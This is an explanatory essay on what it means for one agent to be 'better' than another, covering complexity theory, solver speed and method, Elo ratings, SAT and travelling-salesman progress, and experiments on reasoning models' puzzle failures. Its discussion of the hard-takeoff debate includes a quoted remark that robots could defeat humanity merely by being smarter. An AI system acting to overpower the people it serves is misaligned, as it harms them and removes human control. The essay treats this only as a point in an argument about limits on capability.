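# What "better" means when intelligent agents are compared: the hardness of problems, the performance of solvers and the measurement of general capability

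## What is being compared when one agent is called better than another?

An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists rank agents by test scores, speed or games won. Such rankings matter in artificial intelligence (AI) because predictions about future programs often start from a claim about how much better than people those programs could become. Such a claim may be about the problems agents face, the agents themselves, or what agents gain by solving the problems, and people can easily switch from one meaning to another without noticing.

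A fable in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* separates the difficulty of a problem, the relative performance of its solvers and the value of better performance. Two specimens of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, argue over whether a far more capable "transworm" could exist. The sceptical worm objects that finding the best way through a maze becomes exponentially harder as the maze gets larger. Extra neurons would therefore soon bring almost no benefit, and a transworm would solve worm problems only slightly better than worms do, while using far more resources. The other worm replies that this describes the difficulty of mazes and does not compare maze-solvers, one of which might still be a hundred times faster than another. The value of that speed is a separate question, since a transworm that was merely twice as fast might reach the end of the maze first and eat all the food there.

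### Two solvers in the same maze

A *problem class* is a family of problems of the same kind and of any size, such as all mazes. An *instance* is one particular problem in the class, such as a single ten-by-ten maze. A *solver* is whatever produces the answers, together with its tools and resources, and an agent is a solver that acts. The *budget* is the time, computation, money or number of attempts a solver may use, such as one minute or a thousand steps.

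Suppose each junction added to a maze doubles the work, so that a maze with n junctions takes 2^n steps. Two solvers use the same method, but one takes one step a second and the other takes a hundred. A maze with 10 junctions needs 1,024 steps, which take the slow solver about 17 minutes and the fast one about 10 seconds. An eleventh junction doubles both times. This doubling comes from the mazes and the method, so it affects both solvers equally. The fast solver is a hundred times faster whatever the size of the maze, because that ratio depends only on the solvers' speeds.

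Suppose one maze solver is a hundred times faster than another, and each added junction doubles the number of steps needed. In 17 minutes, the slow solver can finish a maze with 10 junctions. The fast one has time for 102,400 steps, enough for 16 junctions (65,536 steps) but not for 17. The fast solver is therefore ahead by a factor of a hundred in speed, but by only six junctions in the size of maze it can finish. Both figures are correct, so anyone who calls it "a hundred times better" or "slightly better" has chosen a measure as well as reported a result.

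*Performance* is how well a given solver does on given instances with a given budget. The *payoff* is what the solver gains from that performance, and it depends on how the food is distributed, even when the solvers' speeds stay the same. If a single heap lies at the exit and the first arrival eats it, the fast solver gets everything, and would still do so if its lead were one second instead of 17 minutes. If the two work separately through a long supply of identical mazes with a crumb in each, the fast solver collects a hundred crumbs for every one that the slow solver finds. If each receives one portion for getting out before nightfall, and both manage it, they eat the same amount.

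### How effort grows with size

Computer scientists use *complexity* to mean how the resources needed to solve a class of problems grow with the size of the instance, usually written n. Three growth rates illustrate the range.

| Size of the instance | Steps if growth is n | Steps if growth is n² | Steps if growth is 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion |

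A machine that takes a million steps a second finishes the largest n² case in under two thousandths of a second, but takes nearly 13 days to finish the largest 2^n case. By design, growth rates leave out any fixed multiplier on the running time, known as a *constant factor*, so a method that needs 100n² steps and one that needs n² steps both count as "n²". The hundredfold gap between the two maze-solvers is a constant factor, so comparing growth rates would not reveal it.

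Ordinary mazes are much easier than the sceptical worm believes. The number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the size of the maze, but a solver with a map doesn't need to try them all. It can mark each square it reaches and never explore the same square twice, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of squares. The ten-by-ten grid takes about a hundred steps.

The travelling salesman problem is a better example of what the worm means. It asks for the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. There are much cleverer methods than listing every trip, but nobody has found one that is both exact and fast for every set of cities. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

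Checking a proposed answer can be far easier than finding one. To check whether a round trip through ten cities is within a limit of 1,000 kilometres, one only has to add ten distances. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for it would yield fast methods for all of those problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

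These results mostly describe the *worst case*, meaning the hardest instance of each size. The *average case* is the typical effort over a stated mix of instances. Suppose a junction has ten corridors and only one leads out. A solver that tries them in a fixed order needs ten tries at worst and, if the exit is equally likely to be down any of them, five and a half on average. But someone who knows the order can always put the exit in the last corridor, and the solver will then need ten tries every time.

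Programmers face the same choice when they sort lists. Gwern compares two standard methods, merge sort and Quicksort. The work in merge sort grows as n log n even in the worst case, while Quicksort's worst case grows as n². For a list of 1,000 items, n log n is about 10,000 and n² is a million. Yet Quicksort is usually faster in practice, because the lists that trigger its worst case are rare. An attacker who can choose the lists may supply only those and overload the machine. So which method is better depends on where the lists come from.

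### Performance measured by contest

A clock measures maze-solvers well enough. A chess game produces only a win, a draw or a loss, and only against a particular opponent. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, turns many such results into one number per player. ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, a page of the Irish Chess Union, sets out the standard calculation. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's,

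expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings (d = 0) each have an expected score of one half. The ratio between the two players' expected scores is 10^(d/400), so a 400-point lead makes the ratio ten to one, or about 0.91 against 0.09.

In the world championship match of late 2026, for example, the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, had a rating of 2782 and the champion, Dommaraju Gukesh, had 2710, according to Jain (2026), in *विश्व शतरंज चैंपियनशिप में गुकेश और सिंदारोव के बीच होगा 72 अंकों*. With d = 72, the formula gives Sindarov an expected score of 0.602 per game. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, use a printed table instead of the formula, and the table gives 0.60 for any lead from 69 to 76 points. The two differ slightly at larger gaps. At 400 points, the table gives 0.92 and the formula gives 0.91.

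An expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, because a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player who wins 60% of games and loses the rest therefore has an expected score of 0.60, and so does one who wins 20%, draws 80% and never loses. *Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026) reports that the first four games of the match in Geneva were all drawn. This gave Sindarov 2 points where the formula predicted about 2.4, a shortfall far too small to show that the ratings were wrong.

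A draw still changes the players' ratings. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, times a multiplier that FIDE sets at 10 for players of this strength. Sindarov's expected score is 0.6, so a draw changes his rating by 10 × (0.5 − 0.6), or −1. As Jain points out, every draw moves one point from the challenger to the champion.

Gwern confuses expected score with the chance of winning when comparing the chess program Komodo, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94, which Gwern takes to mean that Komodo would win about 94% of the games. A draw counts as half a point, so Komodo could reach the same score with 88% wins and 12% draws. Komodo would be much the stronger player either way, but the expected score cannot replace the chance of winning in a calculation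 that needs it.

Payoff also differs from performance in chess. ETV Bharat's *World Chess Championship* (2026) describes a 14-game match in which the first player to reach 7.5 points takes the title, which cannot be shared, and shorter games settle a tie. A player who wins narrowly, in the shorter games, takes the whole title but only $1.3 million (52%) of the $2.5 million prize fund, and the loser receives the other $1.2 million.

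### Where the question came from

The worms stand in for a real dispute. In early 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam published two guest posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses human ability almost at once. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* rests much of its case on the claim that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". Naam gives the example of chemistry, where exact modelling of atoms and molecules is hopeless beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest and least accurate approximate methods need four times the work for twice the size. He argues that if designing a mind is like that, each improvement will make the next one harder to get.

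In the 2018 Scientific American article *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He inferred that people who can make progress on those problems will not run out of work. This claim about jobs is weaker than the claim that no machine could far outdo a person.

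Gwern replies to both that complexity theorems omit constant factors and actual running times, often describe only the worst case, and have no bearing on what a solution is worth to whoever finds it. Myhrvold's own examples of machine success also weaken his argument, since chess and Go are computationally hard in the sense he means and programs already play them better than people do.

This reply removes a supposed limit on how far one agent can outdo another, but it does not show that any actual gap is large. The worm who speaks of a hundredfold advantage says only that there *might* be one, and the sceptical worm reasonably calls this an appeal to ignorance. Establishing the size of a gap requires measurement or an argument about the particular solvers.

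The two sides also did not always compare the same solvers. Naam counts a company as a single intelligence. His example is Intel, which applies tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to designing better processors, which then help to design the next ones, yet this has not led to runaway improvement. The novelist William Hertling, replying to the 2014 posts, agreed that a hard takeoff was unlikely but thought that the number of copies mattered. He guessed that there were hundreds or perhaps a few thousand very strong human chess players, but millions of computers able to run the best chess software. A program that only equals a grandmaster at one board is no better than the grandmaster, but a million copies of it are a different solver with different resources, so anyone making the comparison has to specify which solver they mean.

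The worms' argument leaves four questions open. How far apart can two solvers be when both face the same hard problems? Can agents be ranked at all if, as the worms wonder, every species has its own abilities and niche? If they can, is there a unit for the distance between them, given that the same lead can be measured as a factor of a hundred or as six junctions? And when is a lead worth all the food rather than only a crumb?

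## Does the hardness of a problem limit how well an agent can do on it?

The claim that hard problems will keep AI from mattering much depends on assumptions that Naam and Myhrvold left unstated. Gwern fills them in and arrives at an argument of eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve a task in such a class only when the instance is small.
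3. The best agent will therefore solve instances only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences.
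8. So the arrival of AI will change little.

Steps 1 and 2 describe problems, step 3 compares solvers, steps 4 and 5 concern payoffs, and step 7 adds up the effects of many agents. Gwern accepts the logic but disputes the premises. If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but this argument no longer supports it.

Gwern's examples for step 1 include planning routes, proving theorems, playing Go and training neural networks. Theorists have found hard problems in all of these areas. But a task belongs to a complexity class only after someone has defined its instances, their size and what counts as a right answer. Tasks such as negotiating a contract lack these definitions, unlike the travelling salesman problem, so nobody can count an agent's tasks and report that most of them are hard. A defender of step 1 can point only to formal problems within such tasks, like finding the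 best timetable.

### What a hardness theorem covers

P is the class of problems that some method can solve fast, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions some method can check fast. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Every problem in P is also in NP, so a problem in NP is not necessarily hard. Gwern's phrase "in NP or higher" in step 2 therefore makes sense only for NP-hard tasks.

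If P and NP differ, no method for an NP-hard problem can be exact, cover every instance and stay fast as the instances grow without limit. The theorem doesn't restrict a solver that gives up any one of those conditions. The hardness results for Go, for example, apply to boards of unlimited size, while people play on a board of 19 by 19 lines. For any finite set of positions, a table of stored answers would count as a fast method. Such a table for Go would be too large to build, but that limit doesn't follow from the theorem.

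The theorem also does not imply that every large instance is hard. If a thousand cities are spaced evenly around a circle, the shortest round trip follows the circle. The theorem guarantees only that every fast method fails on some instances. It does not identify those instances or show how often they occur in practice, and they may be easy for another method. Step 2 is therefore too strong as it stands.

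### Why the theory discards constant factors

The *linear speed-up theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, explains why growth rates leave out fixed multipliers. It concerns the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. If a Turing machine solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for any multiplier c above zero, however small, another Turing machine solves it in about c × T(n) + n steps.

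The proof constructs a new machine that packs many cells of the old machine's tape into one cell of its own. If the old machine uses only the symbols 0 and 1, the new machine treats each block of 600 cells as a single symbol from a much larger alphabet. In six steps it can read a block and its neighbours and write down the result of the old machine's next 600 steps. It therefore runs a hundred times faster, apart from the n or so steps it takes to recode the input.

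Nobody could build this machine, because its alphabet needs 2^600 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers use the same method on a small scale when they replace an 8-bit processor with a 64-bit one. A theory meant to hold for every machine has to leave out anything that changes with the machine, most obviously constant factors. But the machine is part of the solver, so a faster machine still makes a better solver.

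### Ways round a hard class

People solve large instances of NP-hard problems every day, mostly because the instances they meet are not the worst ones. Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. With n variables there are 2^n assignments. Gwern quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 for a program that translates planning problems into SAT formulas. One formula, from a test problem about satellites, had 19.89 million variables, so the number of possible assignments has about six million digits. Excluding translation time, the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds without ever undoing a choice. Rintanen calls this a peculiarity of formulas from standard planning tests, which have a structure that the solver can exploit. Much smaller formulas from other sources can be much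 harder to solve.

Randomness helps against an opponent who knows the solver's method. If the solver at the junction with ten corridors tries them in random order, nobody can force it to make ten tries every time, and it needs five and a half on average wherever the exit is. Some random methods sometimes give wrong answers. A standard test for whether a number is prime wrongly passes a composite number at most one time in four, so the chance that a composite number passes twenty independent runs is below one in a trillion. But nobody knows a random method that is both fast and reliable on all instances of an NP-hard problem.

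The travelling salesman problem shows how much a solver can gain by accepting a tour slightly longer than the shortest one. Researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly, finding a tour and proving that no other is shorter, even though the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. For a "World Tour" of 1,904,711 cities, Gwern reports a tour that by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which is less than five extra kilometres on a trip of 10,000.

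Researchers can work out how close a tour is to the shortest one without knowing the shortest. They relax the rules, for example by allowing several separate loops instead of one, and solve the easier problem. No real tour can be shorter than the answer to the relaxed problem, so the gap between that answer and the best known tour is the most anyone could still save. In practice, the hardness of the problem shows up in closing the last fraction of a percent, which can take an enormous amount of computation.

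Finding an approximate solution can also be hard. If the distances between cities can be any numbers at all, and P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee a tour within a fixed multiple of the shortest, however large the multiple. A better guarantee is possible on an ordinary map, where a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. A fast method that Nicos Christofides described in 1976 guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest on every such map, and most practical solvers come much closer to the shortest.

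An agent can also change the problem. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that steers less well than a person. The owner paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor, so the robot no longer has to do the difficult task of recognising where it is.

Hardness theorems are still useful to anyone designing a solver. An engineer who learns that a scheduling problem is NP-hard has good reason to stop looking for a method that is always both exact and fast, and to ask instead which instances will come up and how good a schedule has to be.

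### Protein folding

In his second post, Naam named protein folding as another case, saying that "some important scenarios" of it are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and what it does in a cell depends largely on the shape it folds into. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model where the chain can occupy only the points of a cubic grid.

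In 2020 Google's DeepMind entered its neural network AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which programs predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the measurements. This does not contradict Berger and Leighton's theorem, because AlphaFold does not find the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 shapes that biologists had measured. It also uses the sequences of related proteins in other species, since two positions in a chain that change together over evolution probably touch.

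Natural proteins are also far from a random sample of chains. A chain that cannot settle quickly into a stable shape is usually useless to a cell, so evolution has removed most of the instances that would be hardest to predict. Even on natural proteins, AlphaFold 2 gives the final shape but not how the chain folds into it, does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and is unreliable for proteins that switch between shapes or have no fixed one. Naam's claim about exact modelling still stands, but it was a bad basis for predicting what programs could do with the proteins biologists most often study.

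### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

Step 2 also has an experimental version, in which researchers make a puzzle larger and watch a particular solver fail. In the best-known case, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out long intermediate working before they answer. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write.

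| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Depends on the boat |
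| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given pattern | Roughly proportional to n |

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they also wrote out less reasoning than on smaller puzzles, although they had most of their token allowance left. When the team put a correct procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same size.

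Shojaee and colleagues measured complexity mainly by the number of moves, but their own results show that this is a poor measure of how difficult a puzzle is for a solver. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so these rarely appeared in the models' training data. Lawsen (2025) offers another explanation in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen says was mostly written by the language model Claude Opus. A simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. Both explanations may be right.

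Lawsen also found that the original tests wrongly marked models as failing River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which no solver can do. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but they reply that the models already failed at three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can stay with the boat and fetch the other pairs one at a time, repeating the same two trips until everyone is across. The 100-pair puzzle therefore needs almost 200 crossings but hardly any thought. Gemini also had little trouble with boats for two, the setting in which Claude had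 failed with three pairs.

Lawsen's other main objection is that the models ran out of space, or stopped because the answer was getting long. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Running out of space cannot explain failures at eight disks, as Lawsen partly concedes, because the full list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens. Stopping early is a better explanation, and Lawsen cites an output that broke off with a remark about not making the answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal or wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, and a model that merely stops early makes no wrong move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the problem of length by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks.

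The accumulation of small errors explains part of the collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8% and ten disks in about 0.003%. The success rate falls this steeply even though no single move has become harder. However, a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point whatever the number of disks, whereas Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth with twelve.

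Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, attacked the error rate directly. They split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and gave each one to a fresh call of a language model, which saw only what it needed for that move. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the correct move wins the vote with probability

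1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. If each call has a 0.99 probability of giving the right move (p = 0.99), using one call per move has practically no chance of getting them all right. If a move must instead lead by four votes to be accepted, and calls err independently, the chance is about 99%. The team's system completed all the moves for 20 disks without an error and without needing the most advanced models, whereas single models had failed on the same puzzle at eight disks. People had decided in advance how to divide the task, so the result shows that this arrangement of models could carry out a plan, but not whether a model could have found one.

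Single models still showed the pattern in 2026. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with shuffled labels, so that a memorised answer would be useless. The prompt gave an explicit rule for which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third disk. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely at the fourth level of a Tower of Hanoi series. Models given the same puzzle therefore fail at different levels.

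Tools alter the result even more. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately excluded tools, and they compare their tests to a mathematics exam in which the teacher knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. That is reasonable to measure, but the result does not limit what a model with tools can do.

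Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, compared the two directly on a different task. The solver has to recover, one term at a time, a hidden formula that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. At each step, it gets the terms found so far and 32 examples. It then has to name which three of the twelve inputs make up the next term, so a random guess is right one time in 220.

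| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors ended another four of Sol's runs with code at the greatest depth. The task can be solved in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, so it is easy in the theorist's sense, yet two strong models' accuracy fell to guessing level. It recovered as soon as they could run programs. In a further test on two smaller models, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in view but did not let the models run anything, and accuracy on the next step stayed below 1%. The models lacked a reliable way to carry out a long calculation.

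### Limits that bind every solver

Some lower bounds hold for every solver that works in a particular way, including any not yet invented. Suppose a solver sorts a list only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k orders. The solver therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or 8,530 for a list of 1,000 items. The bound does not apply to solvers that sort in other ways. For example, a clerk with 1,000 exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can sort them by putting each paper into one of 101 boxes according to its mark, without comparing any two papers.

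Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit agents in another way, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements that are a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days, and extra computing power cannot make up for the missing precision. Here too an agent may change the problem, for example by building a dam to protect a town from floods that nobody could forecast. Gwern cites a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

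Cryptography offers the strongest case that hardness limits what an agent can do. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. If an attacker can do no better than try them all, a machine that tests a billion billion keys a second needs about 11 trillion years, and one a thousand times faster needs 11 billion. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from the venture capital firm Pebblebed, generalises from this case. It argues that theorems about hardness apply to every solver, so hard problems will constrain even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, much as they constrain humans.

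The hardness of ciphers is weak evidence that other problems are hard. P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some instances are hard, whereas a cipher is secure only if nearly every key is hard to find. Cryptographers have to design for that property, and nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use has it. Nobody designed delivery routes or natural proteins to be hard problems, and many of them turned out to be tractable. Even a sound cipher blocks only one way of getting the secret. Gwern lists methods used by the US National Security Agency that did not require a faster way to solve a hard problem. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables and obtained keys by theft or legal order.

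*Universal Limits on Intelligence*, a 2026 essay by Raye, gives a broader version of the hardness view. It begins with P versus NP, which would bind "every possible reasoner", and adds limits from physics and logic, including the speed of light and the energy that computation requires. One of its arguments repeats the mistake in step 2. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Raye concludes that a superintelligence could learn what another one will do only by simulating it. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and engineers regularly prove that particular programs will behave as intended.

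Even with these limits, Raye grants that there is "a great deal of room above us" and expects that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce vast amounts of new knowledge. There can therefore be a large gap between two agents even if a ceiling limits both.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, draws the same distinction. P ≠ NP would limit all ordinary digital computers and plausibly human brains, so he thinks it has no bearing on how the two differ. To defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with imperfect rules of thumb that are better than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution. They would not have to solve NP-hard problems quickly.

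## How much better can one solver be than another?

Step 3 of the argument from complexity was that the best agent will solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals can. For a well-defined problem, we can calculate how much larger. The result depends on how steeply the work grows with instance size and on whether the rivals use the same method.

### More speed, same method

Suppose two solvers use the same method for the same length of time, but one takes its steps a hundred times faster. If the largest instance the slower one can finish has size n, the faster one can finish an instance that needs 100 times as many steps. If the work grows as n^k, that instance has size 100^(1/k) × n. If the work grows as 2^n, it has size n + log₂ 100, or about n + 6.6.

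| Growth of the work | What a hundredfold speed advantage adds | If the slow solver reaches 40, the fast one reaches |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 times the size | 4,000 |
| n² | 10 times the size | 400 |
| n³ | 4.6 times the size | 185 |
| 2^n | 6.6 units | 46 |

Only the last row fits "slightly larger", and even there it depends on the original size. Adding six junctions makes a 10-junction maze 60% larger but a 1,000-junction maze less than 1% larger. Exponential growth can also be slow. If each added unit raises the work by 1% instead of doubling it, the fast solver can handle problems about 460 units larger.

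Gwern objects to step 3 partly because a capable agent can get more hardware, as Google and Amazon have done with their millions of processor cores. A millionfold increase in computing power multiplies the largest solvable problem size by a thousand if the work grows as n², but adds only about 20 to it if the work grows as 2^n. The hardware objection is therefore strong for many problems but weak for the exponential ones the sceptics have in mind.

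The sceptical worm in Gwern's fable also argues that a worm could compute anything a transworm could. This is true in theory, since any general-purpose computer can run any other's program if it has enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper could do the same. But a calculation of 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, takes 18 minutes for a machine doing a billion steps a second and about 35,000 years for a person doing one step a second. Gwern's example is an ant that might understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, which no ant will ever have.

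### A better method

The difference between two solvers often depends more on their methods than on their speed. In 2^40 steps, a method that needs 2^n steps can solve problems of size n = 40, while one that needs 1.3^n steps can solve problems of about n = 106. A theorist would call both methods slow because both take exponential time, but a solver using the first would have to run about 74 billion billion times faster to reach 106. A method that needs n³ steps would reach about n = 10,300 in the same number of steps.

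The travelling salesman problem has a history of such improvements. A solver that lists every round trip can handle 16 cities in 2^40 steps, if each trip counts as one step. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that stores the best route through each subset of the cities, so it never works out the same stretch twice. It needs about n² × 2^n steps, so the same 2^40 steps are enough for 30 cities. Both methods find the shortest trip for every set of cities within these step counts. The solvers that later handled 85,900 cities exactly have no comparable guarantee about their running time.

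A lower growth rate doesn't always make a better solver. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the computer scientist Alan Perlis, that for every polynomial method there is an exponential one he would rather run. In theory, a method that takes n^10 steps counts as fast and one that takes 1.01^n steps counts as slow, but at n = 1,000 the first needs 10^30 steps and the second about 21,000. The exponential method continues to need fewer steps until n passes 9,000.

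Step 3 is true when the rivals share a method, each added unit of problem size multiplies the work by a large factor, and the instances are already big and close to the worst case. Searching for the key to a sound cipher meets all these conditions. A code-breaker with a thousand times a rival's hardware can search for keys only about 10 bits longer in the same time. In other cases, one solver may be ahead of another by any amount, and the lead has to be measured.

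### Progress on problems that did not change

The satisfiability problem (SAT) has not changed since the 1990s, so if people can now solve more formulas, solvers must have improved. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared the effects of better methods and better machines. They ran three solvers written between 1996 and 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

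| Average number of formulas solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old machine therefore did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two teams tie at 124 if a formula counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solves it. The new machine alone raised the average by 27 formulas and the new solvers alone raised it by 41, but together they raised it by 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers tune their programs to current hardware, which may be one reason. MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019, solved 195 formulas on the new machine, more than any other solver. On the old machine it solved only 77, while the slightly older Glucose solved 106.

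The experiment also isolates one change of method. Until the late 1990s, most exact SAT solvers guessed the variables' values one at a time and went back when they reached a contradiction. Newer solvers also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a rule to the formula that forbids that combination. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers of both kinds in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. On the 2019 machine, his plain guessing program solved 4 of the 200 formulas and his rule-learning program solved 98. When another program simplified the formulas beforehand, the totals were 45 and 104, which narrowed the gap from 94 formulas to 59.

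Fichte and colleagues warn that other formulas or solvers might give a different result. They chose formulas that old solvers had some chance of solving and that would fit on an old computer, which ruled out the enormous ones in recent competitions. Their totals show that the solvers improved a great deal, but don't measure how much larger a formula solvers can now handle.

SAT may also be unusual. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each a set of exact methods for one problem, and recorded every discovery that lowered the worst-case growth rate. They compared the speed-up in each family with the improvement in computer chips between 1978 and 2017.

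| Size of the instance | Median improvement from better methods, per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Over 40 years, an improvement of 6% a year makes a method about ten times faster, and 28% a year makes it about 19,000 times faster. Rates varied widely around these medians. Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large instances, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because somebody replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. For example, the obvious way to find the most efficient search tree for a set of n items takes exponential time, but in 1971 T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found a method that takes time roughly proportional to n log n.

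Sherry and Thompson also reconstructed the actual number of steps, including constant factors, for 65% of the families, and found almost the same improvements. One exception is a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990. Its growth rate is excellent, but its constants are so huge that Sherry and Thompson know of nobody who has implemented it.

Some families stopped improving because their methods were already close to the best possible. Merge sort needs at most 8,977 comparisons to sort 1,000 items, 5% more than the minimum of 8,530 for any method that compares pairs.

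### Games with a ceiling

Games can have ceilings too. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Most adults can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon, and no machine, however capable, can beat someone who plays that way.

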